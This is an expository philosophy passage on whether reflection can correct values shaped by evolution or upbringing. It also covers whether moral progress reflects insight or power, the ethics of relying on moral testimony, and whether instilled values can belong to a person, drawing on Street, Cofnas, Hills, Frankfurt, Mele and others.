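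### Can reflection correct inherited errors?

Some realists reply to Street that people can reflect on the values evolution gave them and correct for its influence. She answers that people can judge some of their values only by relying on others, so if nearly all of them have nothing to do with the truth, the values they rely on are as unreliable as the ones they are judging.

Moral reasoning has to start from the judgments people already hold, just as science has to start from observation. Astronomers had to use their eyes to discover that their eyes mislead them about the size of the sun. Revision can remove errors as long as some of the starting judgments are sound. For example, someone who has inherited both a prejudice and a concern for fairness can use her concern for fairness to challenge the prejudice, especially if she also learns that the prejudice rests on false claims about other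 people. Street's point that we examine our values using judgments that are themselves contaminated is convincing only if we already agree that nearly all our judgments are contaminated.

Mistaken beliefs that support each other are harder to correct. A man who believes in a caste system may also believe that people earn their caste in a previous life, and each belief makes the other seem reasonable. Looking at where the beliefs came from can help. If he finds that members of the highest caste wrote the texts from which he learned both beliefs, he has a reason to give them less weight.

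Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer used origins selectively in this way in 2012. They argued that evolution explains why people favour themselves and their families, which weakens the case for doing so, but doesn't explain the principle that we should care equally about everyone's good. Cofnas objects that every evolutionary explanation of a moral belief is a speculative story about how it might have arisen, and offers one for this principle too. If this objection is right, such stories debunk either both the principle and the belief that we should favour our families, or neither.

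Dale and Saad think arguments against all our values at once are arguably the least plausible kind. When an argument would force someone to give up much of what she believes, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument.

### Insight or power?

If people could correct their values by reflection, we might expect societies to improve over time and come to agree. Cofnas reports that Michael Huemer argues that many different cultures have moved towards liberal values, and that the best explanation is that people have recognized these values as correct.

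Cofnas argues instead that many people adopt liberal values because they stand to gain from them. He adds that richer societies suppress violence better and make it easier for people to empathise with others. He accepts that empathy makes people more liberal but denies that it reveals moral truth, because evolution may explain the beliefs based on it. He thinks the agreement between cultures supports neither moral realism nor its rivals.

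Cofnas also argues that much of morality spread by force. He says that in early human groups, coalitions of the majority imposed rules that served their common interests and punished people who broke them. The rule-makers might still have known what was right and enforced it. Cofnas considers this possibility in detail but concludes that it probably didn't happen.

Historians have had a similar argument about why Britain ended its slave trade. In 1944 Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery once the Caribbean plantations mattered less to its economy. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the trade was still valuable when Parliament banned it. If Drescher is right, self-interest doesn't explain the ban well, and campaigners like Clarkson probably made more of a difference.

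That would still not prove that the campaigners had discovered a moral truth independent of anyone's attitudes. A constructivist would say that they saw what their own values already implied, and the history would fit either explanation. But people who change their minds against their own interests after learning relevant facts have at least not been won over by power or profit.

### Taking someone's word for it

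It is normal to take a chemist's word about benzene, but it seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a trusted friend says so. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that even if the friend is reliable, the believer may know that eating meat is wrong without understanding why. She couldn't explain it to anyone else or work out for herself whether the same reasons apply to eggs. Hills thinks this understanding matters because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

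On this view, the man did nothing wrong when he gave up pork after a friend told him how farmers raise pigs. He took the facts on trust but drew the moral conclusion himself.

Critics accept that understanding is valuable but deny that this makes it wrong to rely on other people's moral judgment. Paulina Sliwa pointed out in 2012 that people often ask friends for moral advice, especially when they are too involved in a situation to judge it fairly. Enoch argued in 2014 that someone who knows a friend judges better should follow the friend's view when other people's lives are at stake. Someone who insisted on working it out alone would risk harming others for the sake of their own understanding.

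This seems right when a person has good reason to think the adviser is more reliable. Such reasons are harder to find in ethics, as Sarah McGrath has argued. We can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but we usually have to check a moral adviser against our own moral judgments. Children can't do even this for most of what their parents tell them, so they have to begin by trusting them.

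### Can an instilled value be a person's own?

A value can be justified without really belonging to the person who holds it. In work beginning with a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt proposed that a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it, meaning roughly that she wants to have it and wants it to guide what she does. An addict who hates his craving doesn't identify with it, even if it controls him. On Frankfurt's view, it doesn't matter how the person came to have the desire or to identify with it, so a woman whose parents conditioned her to be honest owns that value if she now wholeheartedly wants to be honest.

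Alfred Mele challenged Frankfurt's view in 1995 with a story about two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because, over many years, she has come to value doing so. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed, and she wakes up with Ann's values and identifies with them completely. By Frankfurt's test, Beth's devotion to work is as much her own as Ann's is. Mele thinks it isn't, because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to assess and control her values, and she can't get rid of the new ones.

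Upbringing is a difficult case for Mele's view because small children have very little of this ability for their parents to bypass. If that makes every early value acceptable, parents could instil any value they liked in a young enough child. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a value is a person's own if she didn't resist acquiring it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to the process. She must also be able to think clearly about that process. But a thorough upbringing might also teach her to approve of how she was raised.

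It matters whether parents leave a child able to question what they teach her. Suppose two girls are brought up to be honest. When they ask why they shouldn't lie, one girl's parents give her an answer and let her argue with it, while the other's slap her for asking. Both girls may grow up honest, and neither chose to be. But the first has had practice at giving up values she finds no good reason for, so if she stays honest, it is partly because she still thinks she should.
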